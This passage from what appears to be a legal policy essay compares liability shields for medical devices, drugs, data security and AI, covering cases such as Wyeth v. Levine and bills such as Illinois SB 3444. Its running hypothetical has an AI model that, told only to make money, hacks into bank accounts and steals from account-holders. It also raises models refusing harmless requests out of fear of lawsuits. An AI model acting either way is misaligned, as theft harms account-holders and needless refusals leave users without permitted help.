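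The main weakness of premarket approval is that it comes before most patients have used the device. A former FDA commissioner pointed out that a product may have a thousand times as many users after approval as it had in trials. Suppose a device seriously injures one patient in 2,000. There is a 78% chance that no one in a 500-patient trial will have that injury. If 500,000 people then receive the device, it will injure about 250 of them, and under *Riegel* most could not sue over its design. Justice Ginsburg, the only dissenter, noted that the Court had not decided what happens when evidence of a defect emerges after approval.

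After the FDA approves a device, the manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries and relevant new studies, and the FDA can withdraw its approval. But the FDA depends heavily on what companies tell it. When the case was argued, Justice Kennedy asked whether a manufacturer that discovers a better design in its own laboratory has to inform the FDA. Medtronic's lawyer didn't think so, and said the market might provide an incentive. Without lawsuits, the company's reasons to adopt the better design are mostly commercial.

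From 1999, the FDA let manufacturers of certain devices file summary reports of incidents, which it kept from the public until journalists reported on the programme in 2019. By then the reports covered 5.8 million incidents. Galasso and Luo found that reports made litigation more likely only when they were public. Lawyers search the public database for patterns, so patients injured by a device with hidden reports were less likely to get help from the courts, whatever the law on preemption. Laws that require AI developers to report incidents only to a regulator could have the same result.

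The FDA has changed its position on whether its approval should block lawsuits. In 1997 its chief counsel, Margaret Porter, wrote that even the most thorough regulation may fail to identify potential problems, and that preempting lawsuits would remove a significant layer of protection. By 2004 the FDA was telling courts that premarket approval "sets a ceiling as well as a floor". Bills to reverse *Riegel* failed in 2009 and 2010. Congress also never created a compensation fund for people injured by approved devices, although it had created one for people injured by certain vaccines.

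Ginsburg suggested a middle course, in which manufacturers could present premarket approval as evidence of due care. A jury would probably take 1,200 hours of expert review seriously, and the patient could still respond with evidence of what the company had learned since approval. For a device whose risks appear only after wide use, this seems better than immunity, as long as fear of lawsuits doesn't keep the device off the market.

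### How far protection followed outside review

Devices that the FDA reviewed more thoroughly had stronger legal protection, but that protection also depended on a statute that gave the review legal force. Ginsburg pointed out that the FDA reviews new medicines at least as rigorously as the devices it approves, yet courts had overwhelmingly let patients sue over medicines, because the preemption clause covers only devices.

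A developer that follows the NIST framework has neither, so its claim to protection is weaker than that of a manufacturer with 510(k) clearance, which at least had to convince the FDA that its product resembled another. ISO/IEC 42001 certification adds an outside auditor, but the auditor doesn't review the model itself.

Premarket approval would also suit AI poorly. Medtronic's immunity covered one catheter with fixed specifications, while every few weeks AI developers may change a model, its instructions or the tools it can use. On the same terms, a developer would have to get permission for each change that affects safety, or lose its immunity whenever it released an update.

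## Medicines: FDA approval, warning labels and Michigan's immunity law

The preemption clause for medical devices doesn't cover prescription drugs. When a patient sues over an approved drug, courts ask whether the company could have obeyed both federal law and the state law the patient relies on, and the answer usually depends on who controls the warning label. Michigan adopted a simpler rule in 1995 and treated FDA approval as close to a complete defence for nearly three decades.

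### A warning that Wyeth could have strengthened

In April 2000 Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a clinic with a migraine. The staff injected Phenergan, Wyeth's drug for nausea, into a muscle. When she came back later that day, a physician assistant injected a second dose directly into a vein, a method called IV push. The drug got into an artery, where it causes gangrene, and doctors amputated Levine's hand and then her forearm.

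Levine settled with the clinic and sued Wyeth over the label. The label warned of gangrene and amputation and said a running drip was usually preferable for irritant drugs, but it had no specific warning about IV push. A drip almost eliminates the danger because the saline won't flow properly unless the needle is in a vein. With IV push, even a careful clinician will occasionally expose an artery to the drug.

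Wyeth pointed out that the FDA had approved the label. The trial judge told the jurors they could consider this, but it did not prove the warnings were adequate. The jury awarded Levine $7.4 million, despite evidence that the assistant had given too large a dose and kept injecting after she complained of pain.

In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected Wyeth's argument that it could not have changed Phenergan's label without breaking federal law. A manufacturer normally needs the FDA's permission to change a label, but the "changes being effected" regulation lets it add or strengthen a warning as soon as it applies for permission. The change must reflect new information, which can include a new analysis of old data. Levine had evidence of at least 20 earlier amputations after Phenergan injections, and Wyeth could have analysed those reports and strengthened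 its warning. The FDA might have rejected the change afterwards, but Wyeth had no clear evidence that it would have.

In 1996, the FDA told Wyeth by letter to keep its existing wording on injections into arteries, eight years after Wyeth had proposed different wording. But the Vermont courts found that the proposed text was no stronger than the old one, and that neither Wyeth nor the FDA had given IV push more than passing attention. The FDA had approved a label without the warning, but it had not decided that the label shouldn't have one.

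Wyeth also argued that FDA approval sets a maximum as well as a minimum for warnings, a position the FDA had taken in 2006. The majority replied that Congress had known about lawsuits over medicines for 70 years and never blocked them, though it did block some lawsuits over devices. Before 2006 the FDA had described its labelling rules as a minimum that states could build on, and it reversed that position without asking for comments. The majority also noted that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, while manufacturers knew more about their own products. Justice Breyer, who joined the majority, added that the FDA might still be able to block some lawsuits through a formal regulation making particular label requirements a maximum.

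### Generic manufacturers had to copy the label

Two years later, manufacturers of generic drugs won a similar case. Doctors had prescribed Reglan, a drug for digestive problems, to Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy, and their pharmacists supplied generic copies. After taking the drug for several years, both women developed tardive dyskinesia, a severe and often irreversible movement disorder. Studies have found it in up to 29% of patients who take the drug for that long. The women argued that the generic manufacturers should have warned of the danger more strongly.

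A 1984 law lets a company sell a generic drug without repeating the original clinical trials, but its label must match the brand-name one. In *PLIVA, Inc., et al. v. Mensing* (2011), the FDA told the U.S. Supreme Court that generic manufacturers could not strengthen a warning by themselves, or even write to doctors with a new one. They could only ask the FDA to work with the brand-name company on a better label for both drugs. The Court held 5–4 that this option was not enough for the lawsuits against the manufacturers to proceed, because federal law did not let them change the label "independently".

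The majority acknowledged that the difference from Levine's case would make little sense to the two women, because they could have sued if their pharmacists had supplied the brand-name drug. Most courts also refuse to hold a brand-name company responsible for a copy it didn't sell, so a patient who takes a generic drug often has nobody to sue over the warning. Generics now fill about nine in ten American prescriptions. In 2013 the FDA proposed letting generic manufacturers update their own warnings, which would probably have exposed them to lawsuits, but it dropped the plan in 2018.

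### When the FDA refuses a warning

In *Wyeth*, the Supreme Court left open what counts as clear evidence that the FDA would have refused a warning. It answered that question in *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019). More than 500 people had taken Fosamax, Merck's osteoporosis drug, and then suffered a rare type of thigh fracture that can happen without a fall or blow. One woman's leg gave way as she was unlocking her front door. Merck argued that it had asked to add a warning about "stress fractures" in 2008 and that the FDA had refused.

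The justices held that a manufacturer must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning that state law required, and that the FDA replied that it would not approve that warning. A judge, not a jury, decides whether the manufacturer has shown this.

Merck had trouble meeting the second requirement. The FDA had objected that "stress fractures" might not be clearly related to the thigh fractures that doctors were reporting. It invited Merck to apply again, but Merck withdrew the application. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against Merck for the second time. According to Winston & Strawn's *Supreme Court Has a Chance to Re-Clarify Albrecht Impossibility Preemption Test*, the judges could not tell whether the FDA doubted the evidence or only the wording, and held that in a close case they had to choose the reading that let the lawsuits continue. The legal-software company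 Tavrn reports in *Fosamax Lawsuit* that the Supreme Court declined to hear Merck's appeal in June 2025, and that 550 cases were still pending in July 2026.

Pfizer used the same defence when women sued over brain tumours that they blamed on Depo-Provera, its contraceptive injection. Pfizer said it had asked to add a tumour warning and the FDA had refused (Bolado, 2025, *Pfizer Says FDA Blocked Tumor Warnings For Depo-Provera*). But the FDA approved such a warning in December 2025, while the judge was still considering the defence (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida, 2026, *PTO 30*). Pfizer agreed to a settlement programme in July 2026. Even if a regulator's refusal to allow a warning protects a company while it stands, the regulator may later decide that the patients were right.

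### Protection follows a lack of freedom

In these cases, a manufacturer is best protected when federal law stopped it from doing what the injured person says it should have done. A pesticide case from June 2026 fits this pattern. In *Monsanto v. Durnell*, the justices ruled 7–2 that a man with cancer could not sue over the lack of a cancer warning on Roundup, a weedkiller. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved the label, and Monsanto had to use it unless the agency approved a change, according to the law firm Dechert. But the majority relied partly on the pesticide statute's express preemption clause, which is like the one for devices. The two dissenters thought Monsanto could have added the warning without waiting for approval.

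| Product | Could the manufacturer strengthen the warning by itself? | Could injured people sue over the warning? |
|---|---|---|
| Phenergan | Yes | Yes |
| Generic Reglan | No, it had to copy the brand-name label | No |
| Fosamax | Yes, unless a fully informed FDA refused | Yes, because the FDA's refusal was unclear |
| Roundup | No, according to the majority | No, under an express preemption clause |

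An AI developer that follows the voluntary NIST framework is in Wyeth's position, since it is always free to add a safeguard. A company that builds a product on someone else's model is usually less constrained than a generic manufacturer, even though it often can't change the model's safeguards. Its limits come from a contract it chose to sign, not from federal law, and it can usually add its own checks or choose another model.

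A good reason to protect companies that had no choice is that a lawsuit can't encourage a precaution the law forbids. But a lawsuit can still compensate the victim, and the threat of one might lead a company to tell the regulator about a danger sooner. *PLIVA* removed much of that pressure from generic manufacturers.

### What companies learn after approval

Fosamax slows the breakdown of old bone. This helps prevent the fractures that osteoporosis causes, but it may also stop tiny cracks from healing. Merck's scientists discussed that possibility in 1990 and 1991, during the clinical trials, and Merck told the FDA about it when applying for approval. The FDA approved the drug in 1995 without a warning, perhaps because the risk was still theoretical.

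Then doctors began to report fractures in long-term users. One doctor told Merck that hospital staff had started calling them "Fosamax fractures", and that every patient in his practice who had broken a thigh bone without being hit by a vehicle had taken the drug for more than five years. Merck's own analysis of the reports found a statistically significant incidence of thigh fractures. The FDA ordered a warning, which appeared in 2011, 16 years after approval. A trial would have had to follow patients for many years to find a side effect this rare and slow to develop.

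Fosamax is only modest evidence that lawsuits uncover hidden dangers. The FDA had known about the theoretical risk from the start, medical journals had described the fractures, and the FDA based its order on its own analyses. The lawsuits did put Merck's internal discussions on the public record. Levine's case is a better example, because Wyeth did not claim to have ever sent the FDA an analysis of the specific dangers of IV push, and the trial brought together decades of amputation reports.

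Lawsuits can also lead to too many warnings, because a company is much more likely to be sued for omitting a warning than for including an unnecessary one. The FDA ranks the risks on a label by seriousness because minor warnings can "overshadow" important ones, and exaggerated warnings can put patients off a useful drug. Consider a hypothetical drug that prevents 100 hip fractures and causes five thigh fractures among 10,000 patients. If an alarming label leads a tenth of the patients to stop taking it, they will suffer about ten more hip fractures and avoid less than one thigh fracture.

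Some lawsuits have led manufacturers to stop selling useful drugs. The manufacturer of Bendectin, a treatment for morning sickness, withdrew it in 1983 while facing lawsuits claiming that it caused birth defects. Later research did not show that it did, and in 2013 the FDA approved the same combination of ingredients under another name. Breyer also noted the argument that lawsuits can raise prices so much that some patients can't afford their medicine.

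*Albrecht* offers a partial remedy for excessive warnings. A manufacturer worried about lawsuits can send the FDA its evidence and propose a warning. If the FDA refuses, the warning stays off the label and the manufacturer gains a defence. This gives companies a reason to share what they know, but it works only if the FDA has enough staff to answer each proposal clearly. AI developers have no equivalent authority to ask. Fear of lawsuits might lead them to make a model refuse harmless requests or add warnings that users learn to ignore.

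### Michigan's immunity law

Michigan's 1995 statute protected a drug's manufacturer or seller from liability in product lawsuits if the FDA had approved the drug as safe and effective, and the drug and its label matched that approval when they left the company's control. The Michigan Legislature's *Drug Liability Exemption; Eliminate* (2024), an analysis by nonpartisan Senate staff, describes this protection as the strongest of its kind in the country. Supporters had argued that lawsuits discouraged research into newer and safer drugs and raised insurance premiums. Opponents replied that Michigan already capped some damages and that product cases were becoming less common.

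A company lost its immunity under the statute if it sold the drug after the FDA had withdrawn it, bribed an FDA official to get or keep approval, or intentionally withheld or misrepresented information that would have led the FDA to reject or withdraw the drug.

In *Taylor v. SmithKline Beecham* (2003), patients who had taken the diet-drug combination fen-phen argued that Michigan's immunity law unconstitutionally gave the legislature's power to a federal agency. The Michigan Supreme Court upheld the law, reasoning that the FDA approves drugs for its own purposes and that Michigan had merely attached a legal consequence to those decisions. A state AI law that rewards compliance with someone else's framework could face a similar challenge.

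A case about bone screws made the fraud exception hard to use. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court held that patients can't bring state claims for fraud against the FDA, because policing such fraud is the FDA's job and the fear of lawsuits might lead companies to bury the agency in unnecessary documents. Michigan patients were suing over their injuries, and needed to prove fraud only to defeat the company's immunity. But in *Garcia v. Wyeth-Ayerst Laboratories* (2004), the federal appeals court that covers Michigan held that they could use the exception only if the federal government had found fraud. An appeals court in New York disagreed, and in 2008 the U.S. Supreme Court split 4–4, which left the conflict unresolved.

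In federal court in Michigan, patients therefore needed the FDA to discover that a company had deceived it. As with approved devices, the proof might be in company files that patients couldn't get if a judge dismissed their case early.

The immunity also defeated claims that had little to do with defective products. Michigan's attorney general sued Merck for $20 million over Vioxx, a painkiller that raised the risk of heart attack and stroke, alleging that Merck had misled the state's Medicaid programme about the drug's safety. A state appeals court blocked the lawsuit in 2011 because the FDA had approved Vioxx. In 2020 judges dismissed opioid lawsuits by the state and by Monroe County for similar reasons. Michigan men who said the antipsychotic Risperdal had made them grow breasts tried to sue in another state, but Michigan's immunity still applied, and they missed a settlement worth hundreds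 of millions of dollars.

### The repeal

Governor Gretchen Whitmer signed the repeal on 7 December 2023. It took effect on 13 February 2024 and does not revive claims over past injuries. Whitmer said Michigan had joined "every other state in the nation" (Michigan Public, *Governor signs repeal of Michigan's drug immunity law*, 2023). Attorney General Dana Nessel denied that the bill was about "opening the floodgates of litigation" (Michigan Attorney General, *AG Nessel Celebrates Bill Signing for Drug Immunity Repeal*, 2023).

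Supporters argued that FDA approval and lawsuits are separate layers of protection, and that lawsuits give the FDA information it lacked when it approved a drug. They cited Vioxx, a weak example because Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a clinical trial, before most of the lawsuits. Their argument about fraud was better. Intentional deception is hard to prove, and they said federal agencies are reluctant to pursue it because a conviction would bar a company from selling to Medicare and Medicaid.

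Opponents replied that FDA review is rigorous and continues after approval, and that the exceptions already dealt with dishonest companies. They said that if the immunity went too far, Michigan should replace it with a rebuttable presumption that approved drugs are safe. They seem to have got something close to that. According to Faegre Drinker's *Michigan Repeals Pharma Immunity Provision*, the repeal left in place a rebuttable presumption that the manufacturer is not liable, and caps on damages for non-economic harms such as pain.

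### Why one state's immunity may change little

Michigan's law probably had little effect on drug safety. Drug companies generally sell the same product with the same label across the country, and Michigan has only about 3% of the population. Suppose a company expects to pay $100 million in damages nationwide if it leaves out a precaution. Immunity in Michigan reduces that to about $97 million, so the company's decision changes only if the precaution costs between $97 million and $100 million.

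Michigan's patients therefore benefited from the pressure that lawsuits in other states put on manufacturers. They presumably also paid roughly the same prices as patients elsewhere, including whatever manufacturers added to cover damages, but couldn't claim compensation. The immunity's main effect was probably to leave the cost of injuries with the injured people and the public programmes that paid for their treatment.

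For the same reason, comparing drug injuries in Michigan with those elsewhere would reveal little about the effects of nationwide immunity. The device studies are more informative because *Riegel* changed the law nationwide. Michigan's law may have had more effect on practices that companies can vary by state, such as how they market drugs to doctors. The Senate analysis suggests that the repeal could change marketing and prescribing, but doesn't estimate by how much.

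AI developers also tend to offer the same model everywhere, so a liability shield in one small state would probably change their safety spending very little. Similar laws in several large states could change it a good deal.

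## State laws that reward following a named framework: Ohio, Texas and Colorado

Michigan protected drug companies because a federal agency had reviewed their products. Some states have gone further and protected companies that follow a published framework, even without any agency review, under a type of law called a safe harbour. Ohio created one for data security in 2018, and it is the closest existing model for AI. Texas and Colorado later passed AI laws that rewarded companies for following a framework, but only in lawsuits brought by the state attorney general.

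### Ohio's defence for companies that lose data

The Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* lets a company defeat certain lawsuits over a data breach if it had a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework. The statute lists six frameworks, including NIST's cybersecurity framework and the ISO 27000 standards, and companies may combine them. A company already subject to certain federal security rules, such as those for health records, can instead qualify by conforming to all of those rules. Following the payment card industry's standard counts only if the company also conforms to one of the six frameworks.

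To use the defence, the company must prove that it designed its written programme to protect against "any anticipated threats or hazards" and that it followed the programme. The programme's scale must also suit the company's size and resources, the sensitivity of the data and the cost of security tools. Some of these factors resemble the Hand formula, since the cost of tools is part of B and the sensitivity of the data affects L. A court applying the defence could therefore ask much the same questions as in an ordinary negligence case.

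The statute's definition of "reasonably conforms" is largely circular. In effect, a programme qualifies if it "reasonably conforms" to the current version of a listed framework. The law firm Vorys, in *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation*, expected companies to have trouble proving conformity because many of the frameworks, including NIST's, have no standard certification process.

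The defence applies when someone sues in tort, under Ohio law or in an Ohio court, claiming that poor security led to a data breach. It doesn't cover contract claims, so a customer whose contract promised particular safeguards can still sue.

When NIST or another body revises a framework, companies have one year to adopt the new version. If a company combines several frameworks and two of them change, the year runs from the later revision. With revisions in January and December 2027, the company would have until December 2028 to adopt both. This rule keeps the checklist more current than the 1960s federal test for car seats. But it also lets outside organisations decide what Ohio companies must do to keep their defence, and a company can keep that defence for a year or more without fixing a weakness that the new version addresses.

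### What Utah and Connecticut did differently

Utah's 2021 law provides a similar defence and extends it to some claims that a company responded badly to a breach, according to the Utah Code's *Affirmative defense for a breach of system security*. Unlike under Ohio's law, as the law firm Wiley pointed out in *Utah Establishes a Legal Safe Harbor for Companies* (2021), a company loses the defence if it had actual notice of a threat, didn't take known steps against it within a reasonable time, and suffered a breach as a result.

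However, the Utah Code (2021) provides that a risk assessment done to improve security does not count as actual notice. Without that rule, companies might avoid looking for weaknesses, or avoid writing them down, for fear of losing their defence. But the rule may also let a company claim the defence even if it did nothing about a weakness that its own assessment found and hackers later used.

Connecticut's *HB 6607* (2021) offers much less protection, only stopping courts from awarding punitive damages against a company that followed a recognised framework. The Office of Governor Lamont, in *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Strengthening Cybersecurity in the Private Sector* (2021), stressed that people keep their other legal rights after a breach. The protection does not apply if gross negligence or wilful or wanton conduct caused the security failure, according to Hogan Lovells' *Hold the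 punitive damages*. Claimants usually have to prove similar conduct to win punitive damages anyway, so the law may rarely change the result.

Connecticut's approach is better for safety than a complete defence, because a company that follows the framework still has to pay for the harm it carelessly causes.

### A breach at a certified company

There is little public evidence on whether these laws have improved security. Few, if any, reported decisions seem to depend on the Ohio or Utah defence, though the defences may still help companies negotiate cheaper settlements. Comparing states would reveal little, as with Michigan's drug law, because a national company usually runs one security programme for all its customers.

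A company can pass a security assessment and still fail to stop an attack. In September 2013 assessors certified that the American retailer Target met the payment card industry's standard. About two months later, hackers used a contractor's stolen login to enter Target's network and took some 40 million card numbers. Target's detection software raised alarms, but the company failed to act on them in time.

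The certificate was evidence that Target had the required controls when the assessors looked, but not that the controls would stop an intruder who entered through a contractor or that staff would respond to an alarm. In 2014 a federal judge in Minnesota let banks sue Target for negligence, and Target later settled.

Even if Ohio's law had existed then, Target's certificate alone would not have satisfied it, because the card standard counts only together with another framework. Target would also have had to show that it followed its own programme, which would have been difficult if the programme required staff to investigate alarms. In Utah, the banks could have argued that the alarms gave Target actual notice.

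### The Texas defence applies only against the state

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, which took effect in January 2026, mostly prohibits intentional misuse. For example, nobody may develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to encourage suicide, violence or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. The developer and user of the model that hacked into bank accounts probably wouldn't have violated the act, because neither intended it to commit a crime.

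Fryc describes the act as giving a defence to developers and deployers (the companies that put AI systems to use) that comply with NIST's framework or a similar one. The actual wording is narrower. A defendant escapes liability if it discovers its own violation in one of four ways:

- feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred
- testing, including deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave
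- following guidelines from state agencies
- an internal review, if the company substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework

Following a framework is therefore neither sufficient nor always necessary. A company that follows one but never notices its violation gets no protection from this rule, while a company that finds the violation through testing needs no framework at all. (The Generative AI Profile is a companion to NIST's main framework that deals with systems that produce text, images and other content.)

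The rule also doesn't require the company to fix what it discovers, although a court might be reluctant to protect one that found a violation and carried on. A separate provision encourages repairs by requiring the attorney general to give a company 60 days' notice before suing, and by barring the suit if the company fixes the problem, documents the repair and changes its policies to prevent a repeat. Otherwise, penalties range from $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation the company could have fixed, and from $80,000 to $200,000 for each one it couldn't.

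None of this protects a company from a lawsuit by someone its AI system has injured. The defence covers a defendant "in an action under this section", and only the attorney general can bring such an action. The defence may also protect a company's professional licence, because state agencies can impose sanctions under the act only after a court has found a violation.

Under another provision, the act "does not provide a basis for" a private lawsuit over a violation of the act "or any other law". This limits what people can base on the act, but doesn't take away claims they already have under other laws. A company might cite the words "or any other law" to argue that those claims are barred too. But Colorado's 2024 act used almost identical words and, in the preceding subsection, expressly preserved every other claim, so its drafters can't have understood the phrase to abolish them.

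In a private injury case in Texas, a developer can therefore offer its use of the NIST framework only as ordinary evidence of care. The state's presumption for products that meet federal safety standards doesn't help either, because it applies only to mandatory standards.

### Colorado required a framework, then dropped it

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whether to offer them a job or a loan. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to prevent these systems from discriminating unlawfully. Most deployers also needed a risk-management programme that was reasonable in light of the NIST AI framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent, but some with fewer than 50 employees were exempt.

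A deployer that met its duties under the act gained a rebuttable presumption that it had taken reasonable care. A company that had broken the act could still escape liability if it found the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, fixed it, and was otherwise following a recognised framework. The act named NIST's framework "and" ISO/IEC 42001 for this defence, so a company relying on those two apparently had to follow both, though a single equivalent framework was also enough.

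Both protections applied only when the attorney general sued. The act therefore combined a compulsory checklist with ordinary lawsuits, much like the combination that works best in Shavell's model. It would have been a useful test of that approach.

The Colorado AI Act never took effect. Lawmakers failed to agree on amendments in 2025 and postponed the start from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI then challenged the act in federal court, and the attorney general, Phil Weiser, said he would not enforce it while the state prepared a replacement, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. A state working group had already proposed removing the references to outside frameworks, as Fryc reports. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026)), and it is due to take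 effect on 1 January 2027.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) removed both the duty to follow a framework and the reward for doing so:

| | 2024 act | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care to prevent discrimination | Yes | No, but existing discrimination laws still apply |
| Risk-management programme | Required for most deployers | Not required |
| Assessment of the system's likely effects | Required for most deployers | Not required |
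| Protection for following a framework | Yes, against the attorney general | None |
| Main duties to the public | Notices, explanations, correction of data and appeals | Notices, explanations, correction of data and human review |
| Injury claims under other laws | Preserved | Preserved, with product liability named expressly |

*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy group EPIC, criticised the loss of these safety and testing requirements. Developers must still tell deployers about a system's intended uses, known risks and limitations. But complying with the new law is expressly "not a defense" to breaking any other law.

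In lawsuits over discriminatory decisions, the new law makes a developer liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. This may encourage developers to describe intended uses narrowly. A developer can't use a contract to make the deployer pay for the developer's share of the fault.

Weiser's office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this promise doesn't bind future enforcement. The Chamber wants either at least 12 months to comply after the final rules appear or a grace period.

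### Bills that would reach injury lawsuits

Illinois SB 3502 and SB 3590, Maryland HB 712 and Vermont H 792, all introduced for 2026, would go much further than the Texas or Colorado laws by protecting AI companies from product liability lawsuits. The bills were still pending when Fryc wrote about them. Fryc groups them with the Texas act, but they are closer to Ohio's law, which also blocks claims by injured people.

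To qualify, a developer would have to test and audit its system "consistent with industry best practices" and send the state attorney general a data sheet. The sheet would describe the system's intended uses, its training data, the risks the developer foresaw and how the developer addressed them, and the results of adversarial testing. A deployer would need only a risk-management framework that incorporates outside standards.

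The data sheet could be valuable because it would give the state test results that a developer might otherwise keep to itself. But as Fryc describes the conditions, the developer would have to report its results but wouldn't need any particular score. Relying on industry best practices would also let AI companies influence their own legal standard, which Hand refused to allow in *The T.J. Hooper*.

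### Should the law reward a framework with no pass mark?

The main objection to these laws is that a company can follow a process framework and still release a dangerous system. Suppose the developer in the bank-account case records the risk of a break-in, calculates that a control would cost less than the expected loss, and accepts the risk anyway. It has followed the framework by identifying, measuring and documenting the risk, but it is negligent under the Hand formula.

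That file would help the account-holders in an ordinary lawsuit, but it would help the developer under a safe harbour that requires only a risk-management process. Ohio's wording partly avoids this problem, because a programme that ignores a break-in the company predicted is hardly designed to protect against "anticipated threats".

Supporters can reply that even a framework without a pass mark makes companies look for risks, and that some would otherwise do nothing. Fryc calls the frameworks "road-tested guides" and considers good governance the stronger reason to adopt them. They could plausibly help a company with no safety process, but "road-tested" sounds too confident given Hurwitz and Lu's point that AI standards reflect little experience with accidents.

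The strength of this reply depends on how much harm the paperwork prevents. The earlier example assumed that a $2 million checklist halves the expected harm, from $20 million a year to $10 million. Suppose a vague process checklist costs the same but reduces the harm only to $17 million. A developer that would otherwise have done nothing then saves society $1 million a year by following it. But suppose a more careful developer, whose precautions and remaining harm cost society $9 million a year, switches to the vague checklist because it provides a complete defence. The total then rises to $19 million, and the extra $10 million cancels out the savings from ten developers that would otherwise have done nothing.

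That danger is much smaller if the reward applies only to state penalties, as in Texas and in Colorado's 2024 act, because injured people can still sue. Rewarding a process framework in this limited way seems reasonable, but extending the reward to injury lawsuits would require better evidence that the framework reduces harm.

A more demanding checklist would help. Trout and colleagues recommend detailed, prescriptive standards for AI agents and a system for accrediting the auditors who check them. Target's breach suggests these audits would also need to test how a company responds when something goes wrong.

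A legislature could also withhold protection from companies that ignore known dangers. Utah's exception is meant to do this, but it doesn't count risk assessments as notice, so the developer in the bank-account example might keep its defence. Counting them as notice could discourage companies from making honest assessments. Colorado's 2024 act offered a way around this problem, since a company could record a violation without losing its defence, as long as it fixed the violation.

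## Immunity in exchange for published safety documents: Illinois and Congress

Ohio, Texas and Colorado rewarded companies for following frameworks that others had written. In February 2026 Bill Cunningham, a Democratic state senator in Illinois, proposed rewarding AI developers for publishing and following safety documents they wrote themselves. His bill would have prevented most people harmed in an AI catastrophe from suing developers that did so for negligence. The bill stalled, and Illinois instead enacted a law that requires similar documents without restricting lawsuits. Members of Congress have proposed versions of both approaches.

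### What SB 3444 would have protected

SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), covered developers of frontier models, the most powerful AI models. A model qualified if its training took more than 10^26 computational operations or more than $100 million worth of computing.

The bill protected developers only from liability for "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that a model caused or materially enabled. The harm also had to result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting without meaningful human intervention and doing something that would be a crime if a person did it.

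The model that hacked into bank accounts might fit the second description, since its user only told it to make money. The account-holders could sue for negligence as usual if it took $900 million, but a developer that met the bill's conditions would owe them nothing if it took $1.1 billion.

This odd result might matter little for a loss of hundreds of billions of dollars, which a developer could probably never pay. But the largest AI companies can afford $1 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit over a loss of that size still gives them a reason to be careful.

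A developer qualified for immunity only if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it until the model's release, and had published a transparency report at release. The protocol had to summarise how the developer tests for critical harms, what results would count as a critical risk, how it reduces such risks and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The transparency report had to summarise the test results and what the developer did about any risks it found. The developer could redact trade secrets and security details from both documents.

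A developer could skip new documents for a model if it did not reasonably foresee a material difference between that model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way.

### Other ways to qualify

The bill also treated some developers as compliant whether or not they had followed their protocols. A developer that had produced a suitable protocol could qualify by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's safety and security requirements under Article 56 of its AI Act, which deals with codes of practice. It could also qualify by signing an agreement that gave a federal agency access to its models for research and evaluation. The agreement had to allow the government to release information about its evaluations of publicly released models, but the models didn't have to pass them.

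This is weaker than either FDA route for medical devices, because even a 510(k) clearance requires the agency to decide on the product. Under SB 3444, a developer would still have qualified even if a federal agency had found serious problems with its model.

Developers could also have qualified for immunity by complying with another state's "substantially similar" framework. A developer might therefore have gained immunity in Illinois by complying with California's AI safety law, which gives it no immunity in California. The bill would have stopped applying if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements. These provisions suggest that one aim was to spare developers from complying with different sets of state and federal safety rules.

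### A weak protocol can protect better than a strong one

SB 3444 specified which topics a developer's protocol had to cover but not how safe a model had to be. For each risk threshold, the protocol needed only an "illustrative summary" of actions the developer "may take". The developer also had to describe "whether and how" it would use outside testers, so it could apparently say it would use none. No agency had to approve the protocol.

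Suppose a developer promises to test its model on 100 hacking tasks, and to consider further safeguards if the model completes more than 95 of them. The model completes 90, so the developer publishes the result and releases the model without adding safeguards. The model then steals $1.1 billion from account-holders. Because the developer followed its protocol, their claim would depend on whether it had acted recklessly. The bill did not specify whether they would have to prove recklessness or the developer would have to disprove it. The account-holders could argue that 90 successful break-ins were an obvious warning. The developer could reply that it had published its threshold in advance and stayed below it, much as car manufacturers cite federal standards to fight punitive damages.

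The developer in the earlier example, which planned two weeks of testing and stopped after three days, would have lost its immunity if its protocol had promised two weeks, but not if it had promised only three days. The bill therefore gave companies a reason to promise little, unless they qualified for immunity in another way. For example, a developer with a federal testing agreement could apparently have broken a two-week promise and kept its immunity.

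A developer's conduct after release mattered even less to its immunity. The protocol had to describe how the developer would monitor a deployed model and respond to critical harm, but the bill required the developer to follow the protocol only "prior to the release". If its staff then carelessly overlooked a week of alarms about unauthorised logins, the developer would have kept its immunity unless ignoring them amounted to recklessness. This is a serious gap for AI agents, because many of their failures may appear only once people start using them.

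### The bill stalls

OpenAI backed SB 3444, and Anthropic opposed it. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* describes OpenAI's support as a notable shift for the company, which had mostly fought restrictive bills until then. Critics considered the bill unusually permissive.

The bill never received a recorded vote. According to the legislative history in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the Senate extended the committee's deadline three times and sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026. The history lists no later action.

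### SB 315 requires the documents and keeps the lawsuits

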